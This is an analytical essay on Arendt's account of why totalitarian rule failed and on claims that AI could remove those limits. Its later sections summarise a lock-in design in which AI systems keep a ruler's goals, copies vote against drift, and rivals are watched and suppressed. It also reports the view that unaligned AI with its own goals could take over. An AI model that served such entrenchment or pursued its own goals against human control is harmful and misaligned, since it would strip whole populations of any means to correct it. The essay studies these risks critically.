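# Arendt's The Origins of Totalitarianism and whether AI could make totalitarian rule last

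## What Arendt argued, and why she thought totalitarian rule would not last

Hannah Arendt's *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951; Penguin edition, 2017) examines how Nazi and Stalinist rule arose and worked. Arendt (1906–1975) was a German-Jewish political theorist. The Gestapo arrested her in 1933, and she fled to Paris and later to the United States, where she finished the manuscript in autumn 1949, while Stalin was still in power. The book has three parts, on antisemitism, imperialism and totalitarianism. For the enlarged 1958 edition, she replaced the original "Concluding Remarks" with a new last chapter, *Ideology and Terror*. In June 1966 she wrote a preface to Part Three, in which she looked back on what had become of the Soviet Union after Stalin.

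In Part Three, Arendt argues that totalitarian rule reaches further into its subjects' lives than any earlier tyranny, yet cannot last. Some writers on artificial intelligence now worry that the second claim may no longer hold. They discuss lock-in, in which a regime or a set of values becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time, and stable totalitarianism, in which a totalitarian regime lasts for centuries, millennia or indefinitely. Whether AI could bring that about depends partly on what stopped the regimes of the twentieth century, and Arendt's explanation is spread across four chapters and a preface.

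Arendt considered totalitarianism a new form of government, distinct from tyranny, and in chapter 12 she counted only Germany after 1938 and the Soviet Union from 1930 as cases of it. She classed the regimes of Mussolini, Franco and the strongmen of interwar Eastern Europe as one-party dictatorships, which tolerate no rivals, fill the offices with their own people and do little more. She left open whether China was totalitarian. In chapter 10 she had called the chances of totalitarian rule there "frighteningly good", but in 1966 she saw a terror "of a different kind", which aimed at remolding minds and, after the first bloody years, did not kill harmless people in growing numbers.

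### From classes to masses

Arendt's account in chapter 10 begins with the collapse of the European class system. Before the First World War, most people had little direct contact with politics. Their class looked after their interests, and a party represented the class. War, inflation and unemployment broke the classes up. The parties went on speaking for groups that hardly existed any more, and millions of people had nothing in common except the suspicion that everybody in charge was a fool or a fraud. Arendt calls them masses, meaning people whom class, party or other shared interests no longer hold together. Isolation characterizes the mass man more than brutality does, and it brings a loss of interest in his own welfare. A movement that offers him a part in a task of centuries may therefore attract him far more than an ordinary party that promises him higher wages.

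Stalin had to create the masses that Hitler had found already existing in Germany. Lenin had encouraged an independent peasantry, trade unions, national minorities and even a new middle class, apparently because he feared a country without any structure. Stalin destroyed these groups in turn. He broke the peasants by famine and deportation. He set the workers against each other through the Stakhanov system, which rewarded individual output records, and in 1938 he bound them to their jobs with a compulsory labor book. Between 1936 and 1938 he purged the administrators and officers who had helped him do all this, and finally the police chiefs who had organized the purge. Arendt insists that none of these groups was hostile to him or likely to become so.

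The result was atomization, the breaking of ties between people, which left each person to face the movement or the state alone. In her account, when the police accused a man, they threatened everyone who knew him, and his friends rushed to denounce him to save themselves. After seeing this happen a few times, people avoided close friendships out of caution, since a friend might one day need to ruin them. Historians have since doubted how atomized either society was. But the mechanism works even if nobody believes in the regime, which makes it more robust than propaganda.

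Total rule also uses up people, so Arendt argues that it is possible only where "great masses are superfluous or can be spared" without emptying the country. She thinks the dictators of small states were comparatively moderate because they feared running out of subjects much more than they feared revolt. Even Germany was too small until its conquests in the East gave the Nazis whole populations to destroy.

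### Loneliness and the logic of one idea

Chapter 13, *Ideology and Terror*, distinguishes isolation from loneliness. Isolation is a political condition in which a person cannot act because nobody will act with him. A craftsman under a tyrant may be isolated in this sense and still have his family, his trade and his own thoughts. Loneliness is the experience of not belonging to the world at all, and it can be sharpest in company. It also differs from solitude, in which a person talks things over with himself but needs friends to come back to afterwards. Every tyranny isolates its subjects, but totalitarian rule also destroys private life and is based on loneliness.

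Arendt argued that lonely people are easy to rule by doctrine. In her view, we trust our senses and our judgment because other people confirm them. Without other people, the only mental ability that still works normally is drawing conclusions, since a person can work out alone that two and two make four. She quotes Luther's remark that a lonely man always deduces one thing from another and "thinks everything to the worst".

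Ideology encourages this habit. Arendt uses the word for an explanation of all history that believers deduce from a single premise, such as the struggle of races or classes, and refuse to correct in light of experience. The nineteenth century produced many ideologies, but for decades they mattered little in politics. Hitler and Stalin added no new ideas to them. They took the existing ones literally and concluded that members of "dying" classes had to die and that races they considered unfit to live had to be killed. In Chapter 12, Arendt gives the example of a Bolshevik who believes that only the Bolshevik system can produce a subway. To be consistent, he has to suspect anyone who knows about the Paris subway, and he ought to destroy that subway.

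The same reasoning helped to produce the confessions at Stalin's trials. As Arendt reconstructs the argument, the accused already agrees that the Party understands history. History now requires certain crimes, and the Party must punish someone for them. If he refuses to confess, he turns against the Party and makes his own life meaningless. Arendt is adapting the eighteenth-century philosopher Montesquieu, who held that each form of government needs a principle to move people to act: honor in a monarchy, virtue in a republic, fear in a tyranny. Under totalitarian rule, ideology replaces that principle and prepares the same person to be either executioner or victim. The ideal subject is someone who can no longer tell fact from fiction, rather than a convinced believer, who might still change his mind.

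### Terror after the opposition is dead

A tyrant terrorizes his opponents and can ease off when they are gone. Arendt noticed that Hitler and Stalin increased terror after their opponents were defeated, and her best evidence is the timing. In 1928 Stalin had real enemies in the party, including Bukharin, one of its leaders, who was comparing him to Genghis Khan. Stalin began the mass purges in 1934, after his former opponents had confessed their errors and he had told a party congress that there was, it seemed, "no one to fight". In Germany, Arendt dates the end of organized resistance to about 1935, and the SS kept growing after that.

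Arendt attributes this to a change in the function of terror. She uses "terror" to mean violence that carries out a supposed law of nature or history, whatever its victims have done. An ordinary secret police looks for people it suspects of plotting something. The totalitarian police pursues what she calls "objective enemies", such as Jews or the descendants of former property owners, whom the ideology has condemned in advance. In the last stage, the police abandon even these categories and arrest people at random to fill a quota for the province. Fear is then no longer a useful guide to behavior, because nothing people do can keep them safe.

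In Arendt's account, totalitarian rulers used the concentration camps to test total domination. The camps were meant to destroy spontaneity, a person's power to begin something that nobody could have predicted from his circumstances, and to leave a creature that only reacts, like Pavlov's dog. *Ideology and Terror* therefore defines terror as the essence of totalitarian government, and ideology as the guide to conduct that such a government needs while terror is incomplete.

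Arendt admits that the Soviet half of the comparison is based on limited source material. The largest captured collection, the party archive of Smolensk, has about 200,000 pages but contains no reliable count of the purge's victims. She still thought it confirmed her account.

### The map on the office wall

Chapter 12 also describes a filing system in which the Okhrana, the Tsar's secret police, reportedly kept a large card for every suspect, with his name in a red circle in the middle. Smaller red circles stood for his political friends, green circles for his other acquaintances, and brown circles for people who knew his friends but did not know him. Lines between the circles showed who else was connected with whom. Arendt observes that only the size of the card limited the method, and that on a large enough sheet the police could chart the relations of an entire population. She takes this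 to be the dream of the totalitarian police, a gigantic wall map that shows an officer at a glance who is close to whom. She writes that the dream is "not unrealizable" in theory, though carrying it out would be "somewhat difficult".

She contrasts it with an older police dream, the one behind torture and the lie detector, of finding out what people think. That dream was impossible to fulfill, but the police can record who knows whom. Arrested agents of the NKVD, Stalin's secret police, said that the agency kept a file on every inhabitant listing his relationships, and that interrogators questioned prisoners so closely mainly to complete these lists.

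The police would use the map to make people vanish. They wouldn't need it to find enemies, since the ideology has already named them. But a dead man survives in the memory of those who knew him, and the map would show the police whose memories they have to deal with. Arendt tells of an SS commandant who informed a French woman that her husband had died in a camp, which led to a rush of orders forbidding any such notice in future. This purpose matters when reading the passage as a forecast of modern surveillance, because watching people to spot and deter dissent is, in Arendt's terms, what an ordinary tyrant does.

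### Practical limits

Arendt never lists or sorts her reasons for thinking that totalitarian rule fails. This report divides them into practical limits, which a better tool might remove, and inherent limits, which follow from what totalitarian rule is.

The largest practical limit on totalitarian rule is the existence of countries outside its control. A totalitarian government has to maintain a fiction, and every fact that gets in from outside threatens the government more than hostile propaganda threatened the movement before it took power. Arendt writes that nobody can dominate even one individual completely except "under global totalitarian conditions". On her account, the rulers must therefore aim at world conquest, and they are likely to lose what they hold if they give up that aim.

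The missing map is another. Without it the police depend on informers, and in chapter 12 Arendt describes a society in which anyone may be an informer and every friendly conversation is a risk. The rulers also depend on mass support. In chapter 10 she argues that Hitler and Stalin had it to the end and could not have survived their crises without it. Much later, she named robot soldiers as something that could free a ruler from this dependence.

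Totalitarian regimes tend to soften or collapse once the ruler dies or steps down. Arendt traces this succession problem to how the leader organizes the state. He keeps it deliberately shapeless, with several offices for every task, and only he knows which one has real authority at the moment. A real successor would have to share that knowledge, but anyone who acquires it becomes a rival whom the leader must remove. Hitler named so many heirs that the appointments cancelled each other out, and Stalin made the position of heir one of the most dangerous in the country.

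In 1958 Arendt still thought the thaw after Stalin's death in 1953 might be temporary. By 1966 she had concluded that totalitarianism had ended in Russia with Stalin's death, just as it had ended in Germany with Hitler's. The new rulers had broken up the police empire, closed most of the camps and stopped purging "objective enemies." They demoted defeated rivals, whom Stalin would have shot. Writers had no hidden work when Stalin died, but now a whole literature circulated in manuscript. Two writers, Sinyavsky and Daniel, were sentenced to seven and five years of hard labor in February 1966, but they had pleaded not guilty in a courtroom and the world had heard them. Arendt still considered the country a one-party dictatorship and thought it could relapse into totalitarianism overnight.

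This is a single case, and it fits awkwardly with her own theory. Chapter 10 presents the leader as a function of the movement, which can replace him at any time. If so, one death should have changed little. She comes closest to an explanation in a remark about fear. Stalin was preparing another great purge when he died, and officials who remembered the 1930s could recognize the signs. Their panic may explain why they united so quickly and perhaps, she suggests, how he died. If that is right, a ruler who never aged would still have been in danger from his entourage.

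### Inherent limits

The deepest of the inherent limits is birth. In *Ideology and Terror*, Arendt argues that each person born is a new beginning and can start something nobody could predict, an idea her readers know as natality. A regime that claims to carry out a fixed law of history cannot allow for such beginnings, and it can never finish suppressing them because it has to suppress them again in every generation. This does not mean that the regime will fail, and Arendt does not hold that human nature will always defeat its oppressors. In chapter 12 she calls faith in a fixed human nature a "tragic fallacy", and she thinks the camps did destroy spontaneity in most of their inmates.

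A second obstacle is the need for constant motion. The totalitarian ruler must turn the movement's fiction into everyday reality, but he must also keep that reality from settling down. Once the movement's institutions became a national way of life, the country would be one nation among others, and its claim to embody the only valid law would collapse. So he shifts power from office to office and starts a new purge when things grow calm. Even world conquest would not end the need for motion, because if the law of nature is to eliminate the unfit, somebody must keep finding new categories of the unfit. On these terms "stable totalitarianism" is close to a contradiction, but partly because Arendt would no longer count a regime that settled down as totalitarian. Her argument does not rule out that the tyranny left behind could last a very long time.

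The purges also destroy competence. Arendt expected them to be a permanent institution of the regime, recurring about every ten years. They help the leader by opening careers to the young and making every new jobholder an accomplice in his predecessor's removal, but they leave nobody time to gain experience. Stalin's camps were full of highly qualified engineers who competed for plumbing jobs, and by killing the Red Army's general staff he came close to losing his war with Finland. She concluded from the Smolensk papers that his methods had wiped out whatever technical skill the country had acquired since the revolution. She warns against assuming that such a state must be weak, since its leaders do not weigh losses as other governments do and can create a good deal of power while ruining the economy. But she argues that they use up people and skills without replacing them.

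Arendt's last reason is loneliness itself. Near the end of *Ideology and Terror* she writes that totalitarian domination, like tyranny, "bears the germs of its own destruction". Tyranny depends on fear and impotence, which undermine political life by keeping people from acting together. Totalitarian rule depends on loneliness and on reasoning that always arrives at the worst conclusion, which undermine living together of any kind. This is her most general reason and the one she argues for least. She gives it about a sentence, with no mechanism or time scale, and it is compatible with a regime that decays for a hundred years.

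### No permanent world, and no end to the danger

In the same passage she writes that the danger of totalitarian movements is that they could ravage the existing world before anything new has had time to grow, not that they might "establish a permanent world". A few lines later she adds that totalitarianism, now that it exists, is "only too likely to stay with us", as monarchy and tyranny have stayed despite their many defeats. The two statements are consistent because, in her view, any particular totalitarian regime will fall, but people can try this form of government again.

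At the end of chapter 12, Arendt explains why she expected totalitarian solutions to outlive totalitarian regimes. The camps treated their inmates as superfluous, people who have no place in the world and whom a regime or an economy can do without. She argues that the masses outside the camps already knew this superfluousness from their own lives. Unemployment, homelessness and population growth keep producing people for whom nobody has a use, and would do so even without Hitler or Stalin. She therefore expected totalitarian solutions to survive as "strong temptations", which return whenever it seems impossible to relieve political, social or economic misery in a manner worthy of human beings.

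## The case that AI removes the limits she described

If totalitarian regimes fell partly because they lacked certain tools, a regime that had those tools might last. Some writers who connect this idea with AI apply single passages from Arendt, as Roger Berkowitz of the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College did in *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022). Others start from lock-in and draw little on her work. The economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), cites *Origins* once, for the point that the Nazi state tried to control nearly every area of life only late in the war. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes how AI could hold an institution to the same goals for millions of years. Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile for the career-advice organization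 80,000 Hours, makes the case to general readers without mentioning Arendt.

| Practical limit | What AI might supply | Who argues it |
|---|---|---|
| The police cannot chart or watch everyone | Automated monitoring of digital traces | 80,000 Hours |
| Facts get in from outside | Control over what people read and hear | 80,000 Hours |
| The ruler needs police, informers and soldiers | Autonomous weapons | Berkowitz; 80,000 Hours |
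| Total rule uses up people | Machines that do their work | Follows from Finnveden and colleagues |
| The ruler dies | A system that goes on pursuing his goals | Finnveden and colleagues; 80,000 Hours |
| Rival states survive | A decisive military lead | 80,000 Hours; Caplan doubts it |

### The map and the lie detector

Arendt thought that only the size of their filing cards kept the Tsar's secret police from charting who knew whom across a whole population. Storage is no longer the limit. In a country of 100 million people with 500 acquaintances each, a map with one line for each pair of acquaintances would have 25 billion lines. At twenty bytes a line, it would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. People supply most of these connections themselves through their contact lists, messages, payments and phone locations.

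The police can draw such a map without AI, but they would need AI to understand what the lines mean. Somebody has to judge whether two people are friends from what they write to each other, and keep those judgments up to date for everyone. Stalin's police used interrogators for this, and a language model could do it cheaply enough to cover whole populations. In a passage quoted in an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile, the philosopher Toby Ord expects AI to allow automated, detailed monitoring of public places, physical and online, and thinks this may make regimes far more stable than those of Hitler and Stalin. In the passage that Berkowitz reprints, the investor George Soros argues that AI is neutral in theory but favors repressive regimes in practice, because it is so good at producing "instruments of control".

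Neither Ord nor Soros mentions the map in these passages. They expect surveillance to stop opposition from forming, whereas Arendt's police wanted to know whose memories they had to deal with after making somebody vanish. A state that held everyone's messages and photographs could delete a person from all of them, which comes closer to what she described, though his friends would still remember him.

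Caplan doubts that better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule. It would make dissent easier to root out, but dissent never ended these regimes. After Stalin, he points out, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. "Closet sceptics" inside the party ended such regimes, after behaving like everyone else until they reached the top. To find these sceptics, a regime would have to know what its officials think, so Caplan takes brain scans more seriously than cameras.

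This is why lists of dangerous technologies often include lie detection. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher whom Clare quotes, says it could make totalitarianism robust, along with social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors. The earlier 80,000 Hours profile explains that a regime could use lie detection to avoid hiring, or to remove, anyone who is not a "true believer".

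Arendt wrote that the police had once dreamed of a lie detector, which she thought impossible, and now dreamed of a map of everyone's relationships instead. Lock-in writers think both may become possible. But the lie detector fits her theory badly. A regime that condemns "objective enemies" in advance doesn't need to learn what they think, and she did not consider the true believer the ideal subject of totalitarian rule. Lie detection would solve Caplan's problem of how to pick a reliable successor, but it would do much less for a ruler like Arendt's Stalin, who purged officials whether or not they were loyal.

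### Falsehood at scale

Writers on AI and propaganda quote Arendt most often for her claim that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is a person for whom the difference between fact and fiction no longer exists. Pope Leo XIV quoted it on October 9, 2025, in an address to news agencies at the MINDS International Association conference. He observed that algorithms now generate content at a scale and speed never seen before, asked who controls them, and said that they must not be "in the hands of a few". A few sentences later he quoted Arendt to tell the journalists that careful work can be a barrier against people who lie to divide and rule. Bermingham's *The Fight for Hannah Arendt's Soul* opens with the same quotation and connects it with the pope's praise for reporters in Gaza and Ukraine. The pope did not predict that AI would produce totalitarian rule or discuss how long such rule would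 last.

The philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh told Rudolphina, a University of Vienna magazine, that democracy needs citizens with a basis of knowledge and that AI can amplify misinformation until they no longer know what is true. He said he agreed with Arendt that "disinformation can lead to totalitarianism". Part of his book chapter on democracy and "machine totalitarianism" covers lessons from her work.

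That formula shortens her argument. In *Ideology and Terror*, people lose hold of reality because they have lost the company of others who could confirm what they see. A flood of false articles need not do this to someone who can discuss them with friends. Ziarek (2022, *Postmodern Culture*) stays closer to the text. She adopts Arendt's claim that any loss of reality results from an attack on human plurality, and looks for that attack in how big data and algorithms come between people. Levine's *The worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial* also draws on what *Origins* says about loneliness, and treats shared worlds as fragile things that both tyrants and mass society can destroy.

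Arendt also thought that the masses prefer a consistent fiction to an untidy reality. *The Seductiveness of AI's Coherent Fiction* (2023), from the Hannah Arendt Center, suggests that AI appeals to the same preference because it makes the world seem logical and meaningful.

These pieces explain how AI might prepare people for totalitarian rule. An argument that AI would also help such rule last has to address the practical limit Arendt described, which is that facts get in from outside. Twentieth-century censors could block a foreign broadcast but could do little once someone had heard it. A state-run chatbot could give each listener, in private and at any hour, an explanation of the broadcast that fit what that person already believed. If people also used the chatbot in place of friends, they would rely on it to confirm what is real. Clare mentions social manipulation and control of information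 only briefly, and he adds that new technology may equally help people share information and organize. Caplan cites the claim that fax machines and photocopiers did this behind the Iron Curtain.

### One man with a push button

Arendt herself said that a machine could change the outcome in the case of enforcers. In *On Violence* (1969), she separates power from violence. Power is people's ability to act together, which belongs to a group and disappears when the group falls apart. Violence relies on implements, so up to a point it doesn't require many people. She describes the extreme form of power as everyone against one person, and the extreme form of violence as one person against everyone.

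Arendt uses revolutions to test whether a government can rule by violence alone. Governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, so if weapons decided the outcome, no revolution should ever succeed. Some do, she argues, because the government's superiority lasts only while soldiers and police obey. Once they stop, the weapons change hands, sometimes within hours, as in the Hungarian revolution. She concludes that no government has ever rested on violence alone. Even the totalitarian ruler, whose chief instrument is torture, needs the secret police and its informers. She thinks only robot soldiers could change this, because they would eliminate the human factor and conceivably allow "one man with a push button" to destroy whomever he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an earlier version of the essay, she cites a forecast that such soldiers would arrive "within a very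 few years".

Berkowitz first applied the passage to drones, in *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He called them prototypes of the robot soldier and argued that they threaten the oldest check on tyrants, which is that tyrants depend on others to carry out their orders. He raised the objection that people still have to build, program and maintain drones, but replied that these people can justify their work far more easily than a secret policeman can, since they never have to arrest or kill anyone themselves. This is psychologically plausible, but it only makes the technicians more likely to obey. The ruler still depends on them, because they can disable an army by stopping work.

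In 2022 Berkowitz wrote that Arendt had seen how helpful artificial intelligence and drone warriors would be to regimes that rely on violence. Arendt wrote only of robot soldiers, but Berkowitz's addition of AI is reasonable. A remote-controlled drone still needs a pilot, who can refuse orders, and only a machine that chooses and attacks targets by itself removes the pilot. Clare makes the same point without drawing on Arendt, noting that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust and that autonomous weapons would undermine such resistance.

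*On Violence* also describes how terror defeats itself. Terror eventually turns on the regime's own supporters, including those who carried it out, until people can no longer act together, even on the ruler's behalf. Arendt thought this best explained what happened after Stalin, when his officials realized that continuing as before would lead to "paralysis of the whole country", which they feared more than an uprising. But a state that ran its ministries, railways and power stations with AI could purge its officials and keep working. If so, a ruler could continue the terror past the point at which Stalin's heirs had to stop.

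### When the ruler can spare everyone

Automation would remove the limit that Arendt thought population size placed on totalitarian rule. Finnveden and colleagues consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They note that an institution today can delegate its work only to humans, whose aims often differ from its own. With AGI, it could automate every task its survival depends on, and a dominant institution could build loyal systems that far outnumber its human opponents.

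Their subject is stability, but their argument also has implications for how a ruler could treat his subjects. A ruler who depends on his subjects' labor has to keep most of them alive, train some of them well, and worry about strikes. If machines grow the food, make the weapons and repair each other, he no longer has to do any of this. He can kill or starve part of the population without losing production. Even the dictator of a small country would no longer have to hold back for fear of running out of subjects.

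Automation would also offset the damage that purges do to competence, since a regime whose software could do its engineers' work could arrest them without losing their skills.

Full automation would make nearly everyone superfluous in Arendt's sense, because the economy would no longer need their labor. That would remove one reason for a ruler to show restraint, but it wouldn't give him a new motive for total domination. A ruler who doesn't need his subjects may neglect them or pay them to stay quiet, and neither is terror in Arendt's sense. Whether he wants total domination depends on other things, above all ideology.

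### Succession and the world outside

Caplan argues that the short life of totalitarian regimes was mostly accidental, not inherent. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and he thinks Hitler would have stayed in office for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Economic failure didn't bring their systems down either. Communist rule was very secure while millions starved, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

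In his view, totalitarian rule ended because its leaders changed. Khrushchev released most of the slave laborers, Deng gave agriculture back to private farmers in all but name, and Gorbachev began mild reforms that escalated. These men softened the system largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by closing the borders, but then it can't borrow ideas and falls behind, and after a few generations its neighbors will be strong enough to remove it.

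This is close to Arendt's argument that outside facts threaten the fiction and that total domination requires the whole world. Caplan also concludes that totalitarianism would be far more stable if no free country were left to compare it with. But he expects a world regime to settle down, because "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. For Arendt, a regime that settled down would no longer be totalitarian.

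Caplan discusses two kinds of technology that could help a totalitarian regime last even without world government. One is life extension, which would postpone the succession indefinitely. The other would make successors reliable through brain scans, drugs that increase docility, and genetic screening or engineering. At the extreme, a state could breed loyal citizens and raise them in orphanages. Of all these writers' ideas, this one comes closest to addressing the limit Arendt saw in birth, that each new person may start something unforeseen. It would remove that limit only if genes determine political character far more than anyone has shown.

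AI offers a further solution, in which nobody inherits power because the ruler's instructions stay in force. Finnveden and colleagues describe it in three steps:

1. **Preserve the goals.** Writing records a founder's wishes too crudely to settle new cases. A stored AI system, or an emulation of the founder's brain, could say what those goals imply in situations he never imagined. Digital error correction and copies in many places would keep the record intact for millions of years.
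2. **Have AI carry them out.** The institution replaces human officials with AI systems that share its goals. To prevent drift, it can start up a fresh copy of the original for any important decision, reset ordinary systems often, and let many copies vote.
3. **Prevent disruption.** An institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily watches everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space.

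If each copy independently has a 1% chance of having drifted, a majority vote among three copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. Very few copies are therefore needed to make random drift negligible. Voting doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share, and the paper's fallback for that case is caution. The institution could keep its systems away from any question that unsettles them, and in the extreme it could halt philosophy or technical progress.

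Such a system could know everything about the state without seeking power for itself, so it would avoid the rivalry between leader and heir that Arendt described. It would also be the one subordinate on whom the police might achieve their old dream of knowing what someone thinks, since Finnveden and colleagues suggest that supervisors may be able to "directly read" an AI's thoughts.

All of this assumes that the ruler has solved the alignment problem, meaning that he can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals he intends. The authors acknowledge that the problem is unsolved, but suspect that enough time and effort would solve it. They expect that if people build powerful AI without solving it, AI systems with goals of their own will take over, and the dictator will lose as well. They also claim only that a lasting institution is feasible, not that it is likely. Their figure of millions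 of years applies if most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

### How likely the writers think it is

Clare says that three forces have ended past regimes: external competition, internal resistance and the succession problem. AI could counter them with military superiority, with surveillance and weapons, and with a system that outlives the dictator. He then makes a rough estimate for about the next century:

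- a 25% chance that technology, AI in particular, makes permanent entrenchment possible;
- a 25% chance that a leader or group tries to use it for that purpose;
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed.

The product is 0.31%, which Clare rounds to 0.3%, or about 1 in 330. He says he is unsure of all three numbers. Multiplying them works only if each probability assumes the earlier conditions are met, and the second then looks low, because dictators who know that permanent rule is possible have strong reasons to try for it. Clare mentions Kim Il-Sung's spending on longevity research. Treating the technology as certain raises the estimate to 1.25%, or 1 in 80, and treating an attempt as certain too leaves only the last factor, 1 in 20.

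Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. His figure is sixteen times Clare's but covers a period ten times as long. If Clare's risk stayed the same in every century, it would reach about 3% over a thousand years. Caplan's conditional estimates are more informative, and they depend far more on political unification than on any invention. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate falls to 3% if parents control the screening and rises to 10% if governments regulate it extensively. It falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains.

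Caplan also doubts that AI would bring about unification. Nick Bostrom had suggested to him that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications make it highly implausible that a country could keep its monopoly long enough. Clare takes the possibility seriously. This is probably their most important disagreement, because without a lasting lead the dictator would still face countries outside his control.

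Clare's 5% is low partly because he expects other countries to resist. One critic of the profile, who was answering a much lower figure of about 1 in 30,000, finds this unconvincing because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea seem to do now. The critic agrees that one regime is very unlikely to control the whole world, but puts the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controls a sizable part of the future at perhaps more than 1%. Clare describes a similar outcome, in which the government of one large country copies or steals the technology and entrenches its rule there, but his third factor requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which a regime would not need if it could defend its own borders.

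## The case that her analysis does not fit AI-backed rule

Arendt and writers on lock-in use "totalitarianism" for regimes that behave in almost opposite ways. The political theorist Margaret Canovan distinguished the two meanings in a chapter of Villa's *The Cambridge Companion to Hannah Arendt* (2000). In the better-known sense, totalitarianism is a coherent system in which a single party builds a state in the image of its ideology and uses unlimited coercion and indoctrination to keep anyone from deviating. Canovan compares this to a frozen lake. Arendt's totalitarianism is more like a mountain torrent or a hurricane. It builds nothing lasting and destroys whatever is in its way, sometimes including its own policemen. Theorists of the first kind found their clearest examples in communist states, whereas Arendt concentrated on Nazism and above all on the Holocaust.

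Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a static AI-run institution, and Caplan describes a world dictatorship that tries to avoid all change. For Arendt, this kind of stability endangers totalitarian rule, whose essence she called "motion implemented by terror" (quoted in *Hannah Arendt's Theory of Totalitarianism*). Her reasons for expecting collapse therefore have little bearing on a regime that tries to prevent change.

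Her analysis still partly fits AI-backed rule, though. In Finnveden and colleagues' design, the AI preserves a set of goals, and goals can require constant motion. If the founder wanted a new group of people eliminated in every generation, a system that stayed loyal to him would keep doing it.

### Counting the years

The definition also affects how long totalitarian rule appears to have lasted. Arendt dates Soviet totalitarianism from 1930 to 1953. Peter Baehr's *Hannah Arendt, Totalitarianism, and the Social Sciences* puts the end in the late 1950s, which would add about five years. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours counts all of Soviet rule, which it says lasted 79 years. The 79 figure looks like a mistake, since the Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and the Soviet Union dissolved 74 years later, in December 1991.

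| Regime | Arendt's dating | Clare's dating |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | 7 years (1938–1945) | 12 years |
| Soviet Union | 23 years (1930–1953) | 79 years (correctly 74) |
| North Korea | Not one of her cases | 76 years and continuing |

Suppose, very roughly, that a regime has the same risk of ending each year. Arendt's two cases lasted a total of 30 years, or one ending per 15 years. At that rate, a regime has about a 1 in 800 chance of lasting a century. With the Soviet figure corrected, Clare's three cases total 162 years with two endings, or one per 81 years, and the chance of lasting a century rises to about 29%. Including the four years of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, which Clare also mentions, lowers it to 16%.

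Two or three endings are far too few for a forecast, but the calculation shows how much depends on the definition of totalitarian rule. Arendt considers it over when mass terror stops, and the Soviet dictatorship lasted another 38 years after that.

Lock-in writers can reply that lasting oppression would be just as bad if it didn't meet Arendt's definition of totalitarianism. Clare defines totalitarianism by the complete, enforced subservience of the population to the state, which doesn't require motion. His greatest fear about a permanent version is that it would leave millions or billions of people with very little hope of recovery, which he considers as bad as extinction or worse.

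But the name matters for estimating the harm. To show what totalitarian regimes can do, Clare lists crimes including the Holocaust, the Ukrainian famine, the Great Leap Forward and the Soviet purges. The crimes on his list killed tens of millions of people, perhaps over 100 million. Most of these deaths came from regimes in violent motion. A frozen regime might kill far fewer people each year, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin. It could still do more harm in total by lasting, but twentieth-century death tolls are a poor guide to how much.

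### Control without terror or belief

Arendt's regimes ruled through terror and ideology, and some newer kinds of control need neither. Shoshana Zuboff (2019), a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, describes one in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, which sets out the argument of her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Her account begins with Google, which had stored records of people's searches as a by-product. Around 2001 the company realized that it could use these records to predict which advertisements people would click on, and that advertisers would pay for the predictions. Better predictions required more data of more kinds, so companies began collecting it from homes, cars and bodies. They later learned that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. The phone game Pokémon Go, for instance, steered players toward restaurants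 and shops that had paid for the visits.

Zuboff calls this "instrumentarian" power and considers it in many ways the opposite of totalitarianism. The companies have no interest in murdering people or reforming their souls. They have no doctrine to teach and do not care what people believe, as long as people do what the companies have promised their customers they will do. She objects to the label "digital totalitarianism" because she thinks it keeps people from understanding the new power and therefore from resisting it.

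The companies' aim still resembles that of the concentration camps, where, in Arendt's view, rulers tried to turn people into creatures that only react. Zuboff traces the companies' methods to the behaviorism of B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards condition behavior and disregarded inner life. The companies also try to make people predictable, but they use well-timed prompts to buy instead of torture.

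They differ just as widely in how much control they achieve. Zuboff quotes the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, who was pleased with technology that gets even five percent of people to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done. That is worth a lot to a drugstore but would not keep a dictator in power. Zuboff is also describing companies, whose practices she thinks democracies can still regulate or outlaw.

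In *Spin Dictators*, the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman describe a change in how dictators behave. They distinguish "fear dictators", who openly threaten their subjects, from "spin dictators", who manipulate information. A spin dictator holds elections and falsifies the results if he has to. He talks about economic growth and public services, much as an elected politician would, and hides whatever brutality he uses. In Guriev and Treisman's account, he relies on a gap in political knowledge between well-informed people, who can see that he is incompetent, and most of the public, who believe his propaganda.

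Spin dictators and fear dictators both want to monopolize political power, as Khalilzada points out in a review of *Spin Dictators*. Guriev is glad that spin dictators hold fewer political prisoners and commit fewer political killings, but he insists in Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023) that they are still dictators. *Spin Dictators* doesn't show that rulers with advanced surveillance have given up force. Princeton University Press's page for the book contrasts spin dictators both with fear dictators such as Kim Jong-un and with "masters of high-tech repression like Xi Jinping".

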